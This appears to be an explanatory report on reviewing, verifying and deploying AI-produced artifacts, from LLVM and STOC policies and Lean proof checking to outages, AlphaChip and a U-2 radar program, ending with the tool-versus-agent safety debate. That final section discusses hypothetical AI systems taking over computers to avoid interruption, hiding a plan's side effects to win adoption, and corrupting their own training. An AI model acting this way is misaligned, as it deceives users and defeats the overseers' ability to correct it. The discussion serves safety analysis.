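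LLVM calls unreviewed output "extractive" because it takes work from maintainers without giving enough in return. Its "golden rule" is that a contribution's value to the project should exceed the work of reviewing it. The policy therefore requires contributors to review the output themselves before the maintainers' existing review. Maintainers can label a contribution as extractive so that others know to give it a lower priority.

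Gelmi's patch came from reinforcement learning instead of a language model, but it would have met the main conditions. Gelmi said where the code came from, had a team that understood why it worked, and answered questions for more than ten weeks. The patch was also short. A contributor who submits thousands of generated lines may be unable to answer such questions, even after reading every line.

One of LLVM's examples of a good contribution includes a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler's changes to a program preserve its behavior. LLVM calls the proof "a strong signal of value and correctness". It leaves reviewers less to work out themselves, although they still have to decide whether the change is useful.

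### When there are more papers than reviewers can read

STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, has a similar problem with research papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. STOC's public list contains 1,665. The committee has 99 members, so if three of them read each paper, each member would read about 50. Outside reviewers reduce that load, but they also have limited time.

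For 2027, the committee introduced five experimental rules:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors give their names.
- The organisers publish every submission.
- An author explains the work in a video.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models but should disclose how.

The video tests whether authors understand their work, which a proof check can't do. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes on the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties, with the presenting author visible. Reviewers don't have to watch it, and watching 20 minutes for every paper would take 555 hours. But they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, even if its theorem is correct.

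In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences should require detailed statements of how authors used AI. Reviewers can use such a statement to see which parts need the most care, but they still have to read those parts. STOC lets reviewers use language models to help check correctness, and expects the models to support their judgement without replacing it. This raises the same risk as in the flight experiment, because a reviewer with too many papers has a strong reason to trust the model.

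### Checking a proof too long to read

In mathematics, a computer can do much of the reviewing. Lean is a language for writing proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from fixed logical rules. People once had to write such proofs by hand. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

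On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean. Reading one line every five seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take almost 12 years. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

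A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Their work had four parts:

1. They confirmed that the statement was the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which experts had already examined.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code, and it produced the same exported proof each time.
3. Two tools compared the theorem that Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
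4. Several independently written checkers examined the exported proof. They ran on the export because it contained no program code that could interfere with them.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on university computers. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. The axiom check matters because an author could otherwise add the desired result as an axiom and "prove" it in one line.

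The communities used several checkers because a checker can have faults too. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a fault in its kernel that let a malicious program pass off a false statement as proved. Nanoda, a separate checker, didn't have this fault but had another. Ramana Kumar, who found the kernel's fault, showed that one proof could exploit both faults.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a stronger defence, a checker called con-leche that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. That proof relies on set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit a fault in Lean unless asked to. Lean's manual still puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends its strictest checks for them.

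These checks also require computing power. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recounts that his own machine ran out of memory when Anthropic asked him to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Checking the Riemann proof let mathematicians be certain that the theorem was true before they understood why. Rubinstein has been using AI tools to write a guide for human readers, but the 265-page draft of 22 November left 13 steps without full proofs.

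### Proving the right statement

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes the statement it is given, but it cannot check whether that is the statement people meant. Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so the theorem is false if it is stated for all natural numbers, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement.

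That mistake would be noticed when nobody could prove the statement. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is harder to notice, because Lean will accept a proof of it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, but readers who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

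How much people have to read depends on the definitions in the theorem's statement, not the proof's length. Mathlib already contained the definitions needed to state the Riemann hypothesis. Axiom, an AI company, has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, many of them new, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully.

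The same problem can arise with sorting. If the statement to be proved required only that the output be in order, as the old `std::sort` tests did, a proof checker would accept a routine that returns 1, 1, 1 for every list of three numbers. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input would exclude this routine, but the statement still wouldn't cover copied comparators or speed.

For video compression, it is much harder to state what should be proved. Engineers could prove that MuZero always chooses a setting between 0 and 255, but nobody has a formula for what viewers will find acceptable. Even a proof that MuZero's settings were the best possible by PSNR, the pixel-accuracy score used in its training, would not have ruled out the slideshow fault.

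## Rollback and scale: how far a fault spreads and how long it lasts

Even careful review lets some faults through. A simple formula gives a rough estimate of the harm that follows:

harm = f × (d + r) × h

Here f is the number of faulty uses per day, d is the number of days until someone detects the fault, r is the average number of days old copies stay in use after detection, and h is the harm per faulty use. Better review lowers f, closer monitoring lowers d, and a quick rollback lowers r.

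The numbers in this example are invented. An online video system produces 10,000 faulty videos a day for two days before its operators notice and switch it off. In a second case, programs call a faulty library function a trillion times a day. Nobody finds the fault for 600 days, and faulty copies then stay in use for another 400 days on average.

| | Video system | Library, one fault per trillion calls | Library, one fault per billion calls |
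|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty uses per day (f) | 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Days until detection (d) | 2 | 600 | 600 |
| Further days in use (r) | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Total faulty uses | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The library's fault lasts 500 times as long as the video system's. The two faults affect the same number of uses if the library's occurs once per 50 billion calls, a rate that no ordinary test could distinguish from zero. The library's fault affects far more uses than the video system's at one per billion calls, and far fewer at one per trillion.

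Harm per fault can reverse the order again. A thousand library faults do more harm in total than 20,000 faulty videos if each library fault is more than 20 times as bad. That may well be the case if a library fault corrupts a customer's records and a faulty video only looks blurred.

A fault can also affect every call and still do little harm. If the library function became 100 nanoseconds slower, a trillion calls a day would waste about 28 hours of processor time daily. At five cents an hour, this would cost all the library's users combined about $1,400 over 1,000 days.

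The video total is higher if each viewing counts as a use. The 20,000 faulty videos stay in storage until the company compresses them again. If that takes 100 days on average and people watch each video five times a day, viewers see a faulty video 10 million times. The video system then does worse than the library, even if the library has one fault per billion calls, assuming each fault does equal harm.

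A deployment that produces an artifact can therefore do more or less harm than one that acts directly. The formula also shows why an exact proof is so valuable for widely used code. For the kind of fault the proof excludes, f is zero, so the number of copies and their ages no longer matter.

### How long old copies stay in use

The 400 days in the example are an average over all calls, and a few programs that are slow to get the fix can account for most of that average. Suppose half the calls come from programs that get the fix after 50 days, 30% from programs that take 250 days, and 20% from programs that take 1,500 days. The average is 25 + 75 + 300 = 400 days, and the slowest programs, which make a fifth of the calls, account for three quarters of the faults that occur after detection.

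Programs often keep old libraries for a long time. In *Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?* (2018), Raula Kula and colleagues examined more than 4,600 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 81.5% still used outdated libraries. They surveyed developers whose projects contained a library with a known security flaw, and 69% said they hadn't known about it. Developers also regarded updating as extra work, and they have little reason to do it when a project runs well.

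People replace faulty software faster when the fault is well publicized. In December 2021, a flaw became public in Log4j, a Java library that records what a program does. Attackers could take over a computer by getting it to record a particular line of text, and governments urged everyone to update at once. Two years later, the security company Veracode checked about 38,000 applications that used Log4j. Only 2.8% still had a version with that flaw, but 32% had a version that its developers had stopped supporting in 2015. A little-known fault in a sorting function would probably go out of use as slowly as those unsupported versions.

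Detection can take as long as replacement. libc++'s 2023 slowdown lasted 20 months before anyone traced it, close to the 600 days in the example. But users complained about the 2024 repair within three weeks.

### Releasing in stages

Operators can limit how far a fault spreads by releasing a new version to a small share of machines first and checking the results before expanding. If they stop a faulty update after it reaches 1% of machines, it affects about a hundredth as many machines as a full release would.

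On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed. Many couldn't start properly to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. CrowdStrike released its main software in stages but sent files of this kind to everyone at once, a practice it later changed. If it had started with 1% of those computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed.

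A small first stage is much less useful for catching rare faults. In the library example, 1% of the traffic is 10 billion calls a day. If one call in a billion fails, that stage would produce ten faults a day, and somebody might notice. If one call in a trillion fails, it would produce one fault every 100 days on average, so an operator who waited a week would probably see nothing.

The first stage can also miss a fault that appears only under unusual conditions. Microsoft tests changes in laboratories and on small parts of its network before deploying them widely, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026). A bug still passed all these tests and stopped much of the company's email and office software in November 2026.

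### A bug too old to roll back

The bug was in a July update for Microsoft 365's gateway servers, which pass users' traffic to services such as Outlook. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that the update passed load testing and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The failure then developed as follows:

1. Just after 8 p.m. New York time on 11 November, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and video service, to the gateway that also handles Outlook. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was already out of service.
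2. The extra load triggered the bug, and servers ran out of memory and processing power.
3. Automatic systems sent the failed servers' traffic to healthy ones, which had the same bug and failed too.
4. At about 11:30 the next morning, as American business traffic was reaching its peak, Microsoft realised that it had a widespread problem. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.
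5. Engineers took another 15 hours to find the cause and start deploying a fix.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance. It adds that the reduced capacity, the Teams traffic and the morning peak would not normally have caused disruption, even together, and did so only because of the bug.

The tests missed the bug partly because they used weaker machines with fewer processor cores. The bug made tasks wait for one another to release a shared resource. More tasks waited on machines with more cores, so newer, stronger servers failed more easily. Testing on weaker machines is usually sensible because they should be the first to fail under load.

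Engineers tried rolling back recent updates, which had no effect because the bug was months old. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive in charge of the software, wrote that the normal rollback tools "were unable to quickly revert the change". Engineers had to write a new update that returned the affected part of Windows to its earlier behaviour. Restarting servers didn't help either, because waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they came back.

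The formula above assumes a steady number of faulty uses per day, but this bug did no known harm from July to early November and then disrupted work around the world within hours. Detection took about 15 hours from the first failures, and repair began about 15 hours after that, so d + r was at least a day and a quarter. That is short compared with the library example, but f was very large.

The outage also shows why shared code is a risk for backups. Two servers that each fail on one day in 1,000 for unrelated reasons will both fail on about one day in a million, but if the same bug stops both, they fail together on one day in 1,000. Microsoft's spare servers couldn't take over safely because they contained the code that had just failed. A standard library can create the same problem across otherwise unconnected companies, and Google's single scoring formula for Borg could create it across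 all the company's data centres.

### Patching in a hurry

Microsoft's outage was one of several that month. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list the others:

| Date | Organisation | What happened | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights across the US couldn't take off for more than four hours | A network malfunction |
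| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments were delayed | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare went down | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified internal network went offline | Maintenance, which the director of national intelligence linked to security patching |

The US government said there was no indication that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft said AI had not caused its downtime.

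The NSA case is the clearest example of a repair that caused a failure. In October, an alert warned of serious flaws, found with the help of AI, in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same explanation. *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* (Toropin and Tucker, 2026) reports that the NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". The two accounts are compatible, since patching is a form of maintenance. Three days later the network appeared to be working again, according to *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people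 familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Clayton similarly attributed the outages in general to many organisations upgrading old systems at the same time. That can't explain all of them. Microsoft's bug dates from July, three months before the PHP alert, and the company hasn't said what the July update was meant to fix.

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, described how AI can make failures coincide without directly causing any of them. AI quickly finds flaws in huge numbers of systems, and organisations then feel pressure to fix them immediately, "often all at once". On the day of the NSA outage, US authorities urged organisations to install a Java update after a security company used AI to help find a bug in Java.

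Delaying a security update also carries risk, because attackers can learn from it what flaw it repairs. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that hackers now use language models to find these flaws by analyzing updates, then exploit them on machines that haven't been updated.

Suppose a company has 100,000 computers, and a new security update will crash 1% of them. If the company updates them all today, 1,000 will crash. If it updates only 1,000 today, ten will crash and it can fix the update before tomorrow, but the other 99,000 will stay open to attack for a day. If attackers break into one in 10,000 unpatched computers per day, the delay will lead to about ten break-ins, and releasing in stages is probably better. If they break into one in 100, the delay will lead to 990, and since a break-in is usually worse than a crash, the company should probably update everything at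 once.

The same reasoning applies to AI-written code. Engineers can repair a slow sorting function carefully and in stages, but they may have to act faster if the function lets attackers read a program's memory.

### AlphaChip: an artifact that can't be recalled

Software can at least be replaced without changing the hardware. A chip layout is also an artifact, but once the chip is made, the layout is a physical pattern of silicon and metal, and nobody can return it to an earlier version.

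AlphaChip is Google's reinforcement learning system for designing chip layouts. According to The Decoder, it treats the task as a kind of game, as AlphaGo and AlphaZero do, and places components on a grid one at a time. A neural network learns how connected components relate to each other, so practice on one chip can help with the next. AlphaChip is related to the search agents but isn't one of them, because it doesn't use Monte Carlo tree search.

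Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that AlphaChip has contributed to three generations of Google's TPUs and to Axion, a general-purpose processor for data centres. MediaTek, a large chip designer, has extended the method for its own products. AlphaChip laid out 25 blocks of Trillium, the sixth TPU generation, with wires 6.2% shorter on average than in layouts by Google's human designers. Shorter wires reduce delays and power use. The Stack quotes DeepMind as saying that AlphaChip has supplied more of the layout with each generation.

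In the harm formula, r for a faulty chip is the rest of its working life unless the owner replaces it. In 1994, for example, a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions, about one in nine billion random ones by Intel's estimate. Programmers could avoid the fault by adding steps to their software, but only a new chip fixed it completely. Intel offered free replacements and set aside $475 million.

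That fault, however, was in the chip's logic, not its layout. A layout tool decides where components go, and engineers use other programs to check the connections and signal timing before manufacture. A poor layout that passes these checks is more likely to make the chip waste power than give wrong answers. If a layout made each of 100,000 chips use two extra watts for five years, the total waste would be about 8.8 million kilowatt-hours, which would be expensive but cause no sudden damage.

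A chip can't be rolled back once it is manufactured, so review beforehand matters much more than it does for software. This review also has an advantage over reviewing an online system, because engineers can compare AlphaChip's layout for a block with a human one and choose the better before building anything.

### The dispute over AlphaChip's results

Researchers disagree about how well AlphaChip compares with other automatic methods. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the first paper on the system, claimed that AlphaChip beat the best existing methods and produced layouts "superior or comparable to human experts".

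Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and other chip-design researchers tried to check this using the code Google had released. One of their main comparisons was with simulated annealing, a much older method that makes random changes to a layout. At first it accepts many changes that make the layout worse, which helps it escape mediocre solutions, and later it accepts fewer and fewer. If this simple method works as well with similar computing power, chip designers have less reason to train a neural network.

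Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had not let the agent practise on other chips first, had given it far less computing power than the original work used and had stopped training too early. They also considered the test chips too old to represent modern designs.

In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues address several of these points. They tested the latest AlphaChip release, both from scratch and with earlier training, and examined Google's newer instructions for training it on other chips first. They added test designs for modern manufacturing and a stronger version of simulated annealing. They also used a commercial design program to complete each layout and measure its power, speed and area. These measurements matter because AlphaChip's training score uses quick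 estimates, and a layout can do well on those without making a better chip. They conclude that nobody has yet confirmed two of the main claims made for the method, that it works well on larger designs and that training on other chips first helps.

Google's use of AlphaChip in several generations of chips is good evidence that its layouts are fit for manufacture. It doesn't settle the dispute, because the 6.2% figure compares AlphaChip with people, not with simulated annealing or commercial software, and measures wire length rather than the finished chip's speed or power use. If AlphaChip lost to those other methods, the manufactured chips would not be faulty as a result, but Google could have obtained similar or better layouts with fewer resources.

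### A MuZero-based program on a spy plane

On 15 December 2020, the US Air Force gave a program based on MuZero control of a radar during a U-2 spy plane's training flight in California. The program acted directly, but on only one aircraft, so its scale was tiny. In a war, however, one of its decisions could lead to deaths.

The Air Force's program, ARTUµ, learned by playing a simulated game in which it gained points for finding enemy targets and lost points if the U-2 was shot down (Kahn, 2020, *Air Force A.I. test raises concerns over killer robots*). DeepMind had published the MuZero method but said it had no part in the project and learned of it from the press. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AI Copilot*, the program trained on more than half a million simulated runs.

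The flight took place during a simulated missile strike. ARTUµ looked for enemy missile launchers while the pilot watched for hostile aircraft, and both needed the same radar. While the radar was being used to search for launchers, it could not be used to protect the plane.

The Air Force's announcement describes the pilot and the program as sharing the radar and coordinating its use, and doesn't mention an override. Will Roper, the Air Force official in charge of the technology, wrote in an article quoted in TWZ's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane’s Sensors* (2020) that ARTUµ made the final decisions on how to divide the radar between the two tasks, "with no pilot override". An Air Force spokesman confirmed that the designers had deliberately left out a manual override to "provoke thought and learning" during the test.

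The pilot still flew the aircraft, and ARTUµ couldn't steer it. The program had complete control of the radar, so the pilot couldn't overrule how it used the radar, but its access to other systems was switched off. Roper compared this safeguard to a breaker box, and operators could set the switches differently for another mission. The pilot later said that the program's role was "very narrow" and that they had remained in command for the most part. It isn't clear from these accounts whether the pilot could have shut the program down in an emergency.

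Limits on access don't make the permitted decisions safe, as the slideshow fault on YouTube showed. On the U-2, pointing the radar at the wrong task could mean missing a launcher or an approaching fighter, and no rollback could undo either. The training score had to set how many found targets would offset losing the aircraft. If that number was wrong, the program would take too many risks or too few, and the pilot couldn't correct its choice during the flight.

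Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor and spokesperson for Stop Killer Robots, objected that the reconnaissance in the exercise had helped to select targets for a missile strike. Sharkey argued that letting software direct lethal action was only a small step further, and thought that the military's wish to act at "machine speed" would make human oversight meaningless. In terms of the harm formula, a decision may take effect in less time than d, so detecting a mistake would come too late to help.

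Roper agreed that the Air Force wasn't ready for fully autonomous aircraft, because an enemy could too easily trick AI systems of the time into wrong decisions. An enemy who finds a trick will use it whenever it is most useful, so these faults don't occur at a steady random rate. The Air Force designed ARTUµ to transfer easily to other systems. If many aircraft carried the same program, one trick might work against all of them.

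## Whether producing rather than acting makes a system safe

Most of the systems described so far have one narrow skill. Since 2012, researchers have argued about whether an AI far more capable than people would be safe if it only produced answers and left humans to act on them. They call such a system a tool or an oracle, and one that acts on its own conclusions an agent. AlphaDev fits both descriptions. It learned by making moves in a game, as an agent does, but people received only its finished code.

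### Reporting instead of executing

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tools while reviewing the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, objected that the charity took it for granted that a general AI would act to maximise some goal. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. He describes tools and agents as programs with two steps:

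| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action scores highest, using existing data | The same |
| Step 2 | Show the user this action, its likely results and the alternatives | Carry out the action |

Karnofsky argues that in nearly all modern software, programmers can separate the two steps and choose what the second one does. A tool may misunderstand a question, but neither of its steps rewards misleading the user.

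DeepMind's two cooling systems resemble this report's two categories. The 2016 system recommended settings to operators, and the 2018 system applied them itself. Recommending and applying were separable steps, as Karnofsky said, but within about two years operators no longer carried out the second. The libc++ case shows another way a proposal can turn into action. AlphaDev only proposed a sorting routine, but once people had added it to the library, it ran without anyone approving each use.

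Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), denying that most software makes suggestions. A computer reallocates its memory without user approval, a car adjusts its fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. In most cases, human advice would take too much work or add too little. If a person took five seconds to approve each of YouTube's compression settings for a ten-minute video, the work would take 25 hours.

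Yudkowsky also thought the tool's second step was much harder than it sounds. A chess computer can recommend a pawn move, but its full reason is a tree of billions of continuations. An AI might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people might not be able to confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. Designers could require plans that users understand, but the program would then have to choose its explanations by their predicted effect on users' beliefs. If the program's score also depended on how happy the users were, the highest-scoring answer might be one that persuaded them to take drugs.

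At the end of his reply, Yudkowsky admitted that he had made little progress in stating precisely what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions. The libc++ review provides part of an answer. The reviewers knew about slow comparators, which the sorting game left out, and the code was short enough for them to read, so their approval added information that the search lacked.

### Harmful plans that score well

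The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the tool proposal in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines designers who give a powerful AI a formal test of success and let it search for any solution that passes. The search may find one that passes in a harmful way the designers did not foresee. If a user then carries out that solution, the result is as bad as if the AI had done so itself.

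Bostrom's second concern is about sophisticated searches, which also have to plan their own work, such as which methods to try and how much computing power to use. A capable enough search might find that the best first step is to take over more computers and stop people from interrupting it.

Simple searches already produce surprising solutions. In one of Bostrom's examples, an evolutionary program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, without the capacitor engineers normally use. Its circuit acted as a radio receiver and picked up a signal from nearby computers.

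MuZero's slideshow fault is a mild case of the same problem, because giving more bits to the transitions could raise the score while making most of the frames look worse. AlphaTensor had much less risk of this kind because its test was the definition of matrix multiplication, so any algorithm that passed was correct in exact arithmetic. The test didn't cover rounding error, which varied widely among the algorithms AlphaTensor found.

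Neither DeepMind agent provides evidence for or against Bostrom's second concern. On each move, AlphaDev adds a processor instruction and MuZero chooses a number, so neither could express a plan to take over computers. They would have stayed within their tasks whether or not Bostrom is right about more capable systems.

Much also depends on whether the search scores plans or messages to the user. *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, explains why this matters. Suppose plan A does most of what the user asked for but has a serious side effect, while plan B does less and is harmless. The numbers are invented:

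| Message to the user | Score of the plan | Chance the user adopts it | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, described fully | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Plan A, with the side effect left out | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Plan B, described fully | 6 | 90% | 5.4 |

A tool that scores plans uses only the first column of numbers. It ranks plan A first but gains nothing by hiding that plan's side effect, so the user can see the side effect and choose plan B. A system that scores its messages by their results uses the last column and picks the misleading description.

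DeepMind rewarded AlphaDev for producing correct, fast code, regardless of what reviewers thought of it. If DeepMind had instead rewarded it for getting patches accepted into libc++, code with faults that reviewers missed would have scored as highly as good code.

Scoring plans doesn't stop users from overlooking a side effect that nobody tried to hide. *Tools versus agents* adds that a plan will usually work better if the AI oversees it. The highest-rated plans will therefore tend to bring users back to the AI for more advice, even if it has no preferences of its own.

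### Pressure to remove the human step

Even if tools are safer, companies may not keep using them. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues that competition favours agents. Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, applies Amdahl's law, a rule about how far a process can speed up when one of its steps stays slow:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the time that the human step takes

If human review takes half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. As the AI improves, operators therefore gain more by removing the reviewer. People also check less as they come to trust a system, and their interventions can start to do harm. Branwen writes that from about 2007, chess teams of humans and computers increasingly won because the humans on the opposing team made mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

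Branwen's second argument is that agents also learn better, because they can choose which data to collect.

The cooling system supports both arguments. The operators asked DeepMind to remove the review step. Direct control also made it practical to vary the settings often, which can produce more useful training data.

Despite this pressure, learned agents don't always displace code that people can review. For its Borg scheduler, Google chose a readable formula over deep reinforcement learning, though this may not have reduced performance. But the formula places jobs without anyone's approval, so the case gives no reason to expect companies to keep people approving individual decisions.

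Amdahl's law helps explain why people still do reviews in some places. The libc++ review took more than ten weeks, but it happened once and didn't slow any later sort. The pressure to drop review is strongest when a person has to approve every use. For artifacts, it grows when AI produces them faster than people can review them, as STOC's organisers have found with research papers.

Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". Karnofsky had already considered a version of this argument, in which developers build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that such developers would be ignoring ordinary caution and would probably ignore any theory of safe agents too. He favoured security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

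### How much harm a few decisions can do

A system that acts may still be fairly safe if people can correct it before its mistakes add up. *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. The outcome then depends only on the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than its operators need to collect new data and retrain it.

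Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also gives a mathematical version. Let ρ be the largest difference that one decision can make, k the number of decisions before the operators can train the system on the results, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that behaves as intended, below a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

With 100 times as many decisions, this limit grows only tenfold, so the average loss per decision falls. But the limit is useful only if ρ × k, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

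A compression setting for one frame has a tiny ρ, though k can be very large. At 500 hours of uploads a minute, compressing a week's videos once each would require about 540 billion settings. If every setting were bad and each cost Google a thousandth of a cent, the damage would be about $5.4 million, which the company could easily absorb.

The situation is therefore low-stakes, but Christiano's argument also requires operators to keep training the system on the decisions it faces in practice. YouTube isn't known to do this, and its engineers fixed the slideshow fault with hand-written rules.

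Measured by ρ, producing an artifact can be riskier than acting. Adding AlphaDev's code to libc++ was a single decision, but the code is used a huge number of times. Each sort matters little, but AlphaDev doesn't make a new choice each time, so good choices can't offset bad ones and there is no retraining between uses. Here ρ includes the harm from every use until users receive a corrected version, which can take years. Careful testing kept the risk small, and the later slowdowns did limited damage, but a fault in a widely used encryption routine could be far worse.

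The radar program on the U-2 spy plane was a high-stakes system, at least in the war it was meant for. One wrong choice could have led to the loss of the aircraft before anyone could retrain the program.

Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano warns that a situation can get worse through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. His definition of low stakes also assumes that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take resources from people. MuZero can't do either on YouTube, but a much more capable system in the same job might be able to, and the job would then no longer be low-stakes.

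### AI that only predicts

More recently, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed making a system safe through how people train it. Their Scientist AI, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, would develop theories to explain data and use them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. They argue that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals, meaning it prefers some outcomes to others. Removing any one of these should prevent most of the danger. Scientist AI would have no goals, and its only actions would be to give probabilities.

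They give a chess-playing AI as one example of a system with a goal, because it prefers winning to losing. By the same standard, AlphaDev has a goal, because its training rewarded it for winning the sorting game. So an AI that only produces code can still be an agent in their sense. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls their approach an architectural bet, because it tries to turn growing capability into better explanations instead of more freedom to act.

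Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the idea mathematically. In their design, training never rewards a predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. The training data also separate facts from claims, so a sentence in a book counts only as evidence that someone wrote it. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much the answer would raise the risk of harm, and withholds it if the increase is too large. Under certain assumptions, they prove that

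chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how well each meets the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof doesn't give values for R or C. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and C to be small because training never rewards those errors. The result doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build using the predictor.

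That last exclusion matters because such an agent would be easy to build. The 2025 proposal acknowledges that a program could repeatedly ask what an agent would do and then carry out the answers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts any question-answering system that interacts with a lasting world as an agent whose actions are text. In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues put any agency the system needs into separate code that people can inspect, and use the predictor to check proposed actions. Bengio agreed when Wiblin suggested in an interview that the idea was more compatible with agency than people had realised, and said he could have explained it better. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls.

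Predictions can also change the events they describe, as *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) and *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) point out. Suppose an AI forecasts that 5% of a bank's customers will withdraw their savings. The other customers stay calm, and only 5% withdraw. If the AI had forecast 60%, customers would have panicked and 60% would have withdrawn. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy alone can't determine which one to publish. The paper on set-valued oracles proposes answering with a set of values instead of picking one. Bengio and colleagues would have the inspectable code choose the forecast, using criteria that people have audited. AlphaTensor's algorithms don't have this problem, because they stay correct whatever people do after reading them.

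### Four possible sources of safety

The debate involves four reasons why a system might be safe:

- People have to adopt its output before the output has any effect.
- People can easily verify the output.
- The system can take only a few kinds of action.
- The system has little ability or information outside its task.

Most of the systems have several of these protections at once:

| | Adoption needed | Easy to verify | Few actions | Narrow ability |
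|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | Yes | Yes, in exact arithmetic | Yes, only lists of numbers | Yes |
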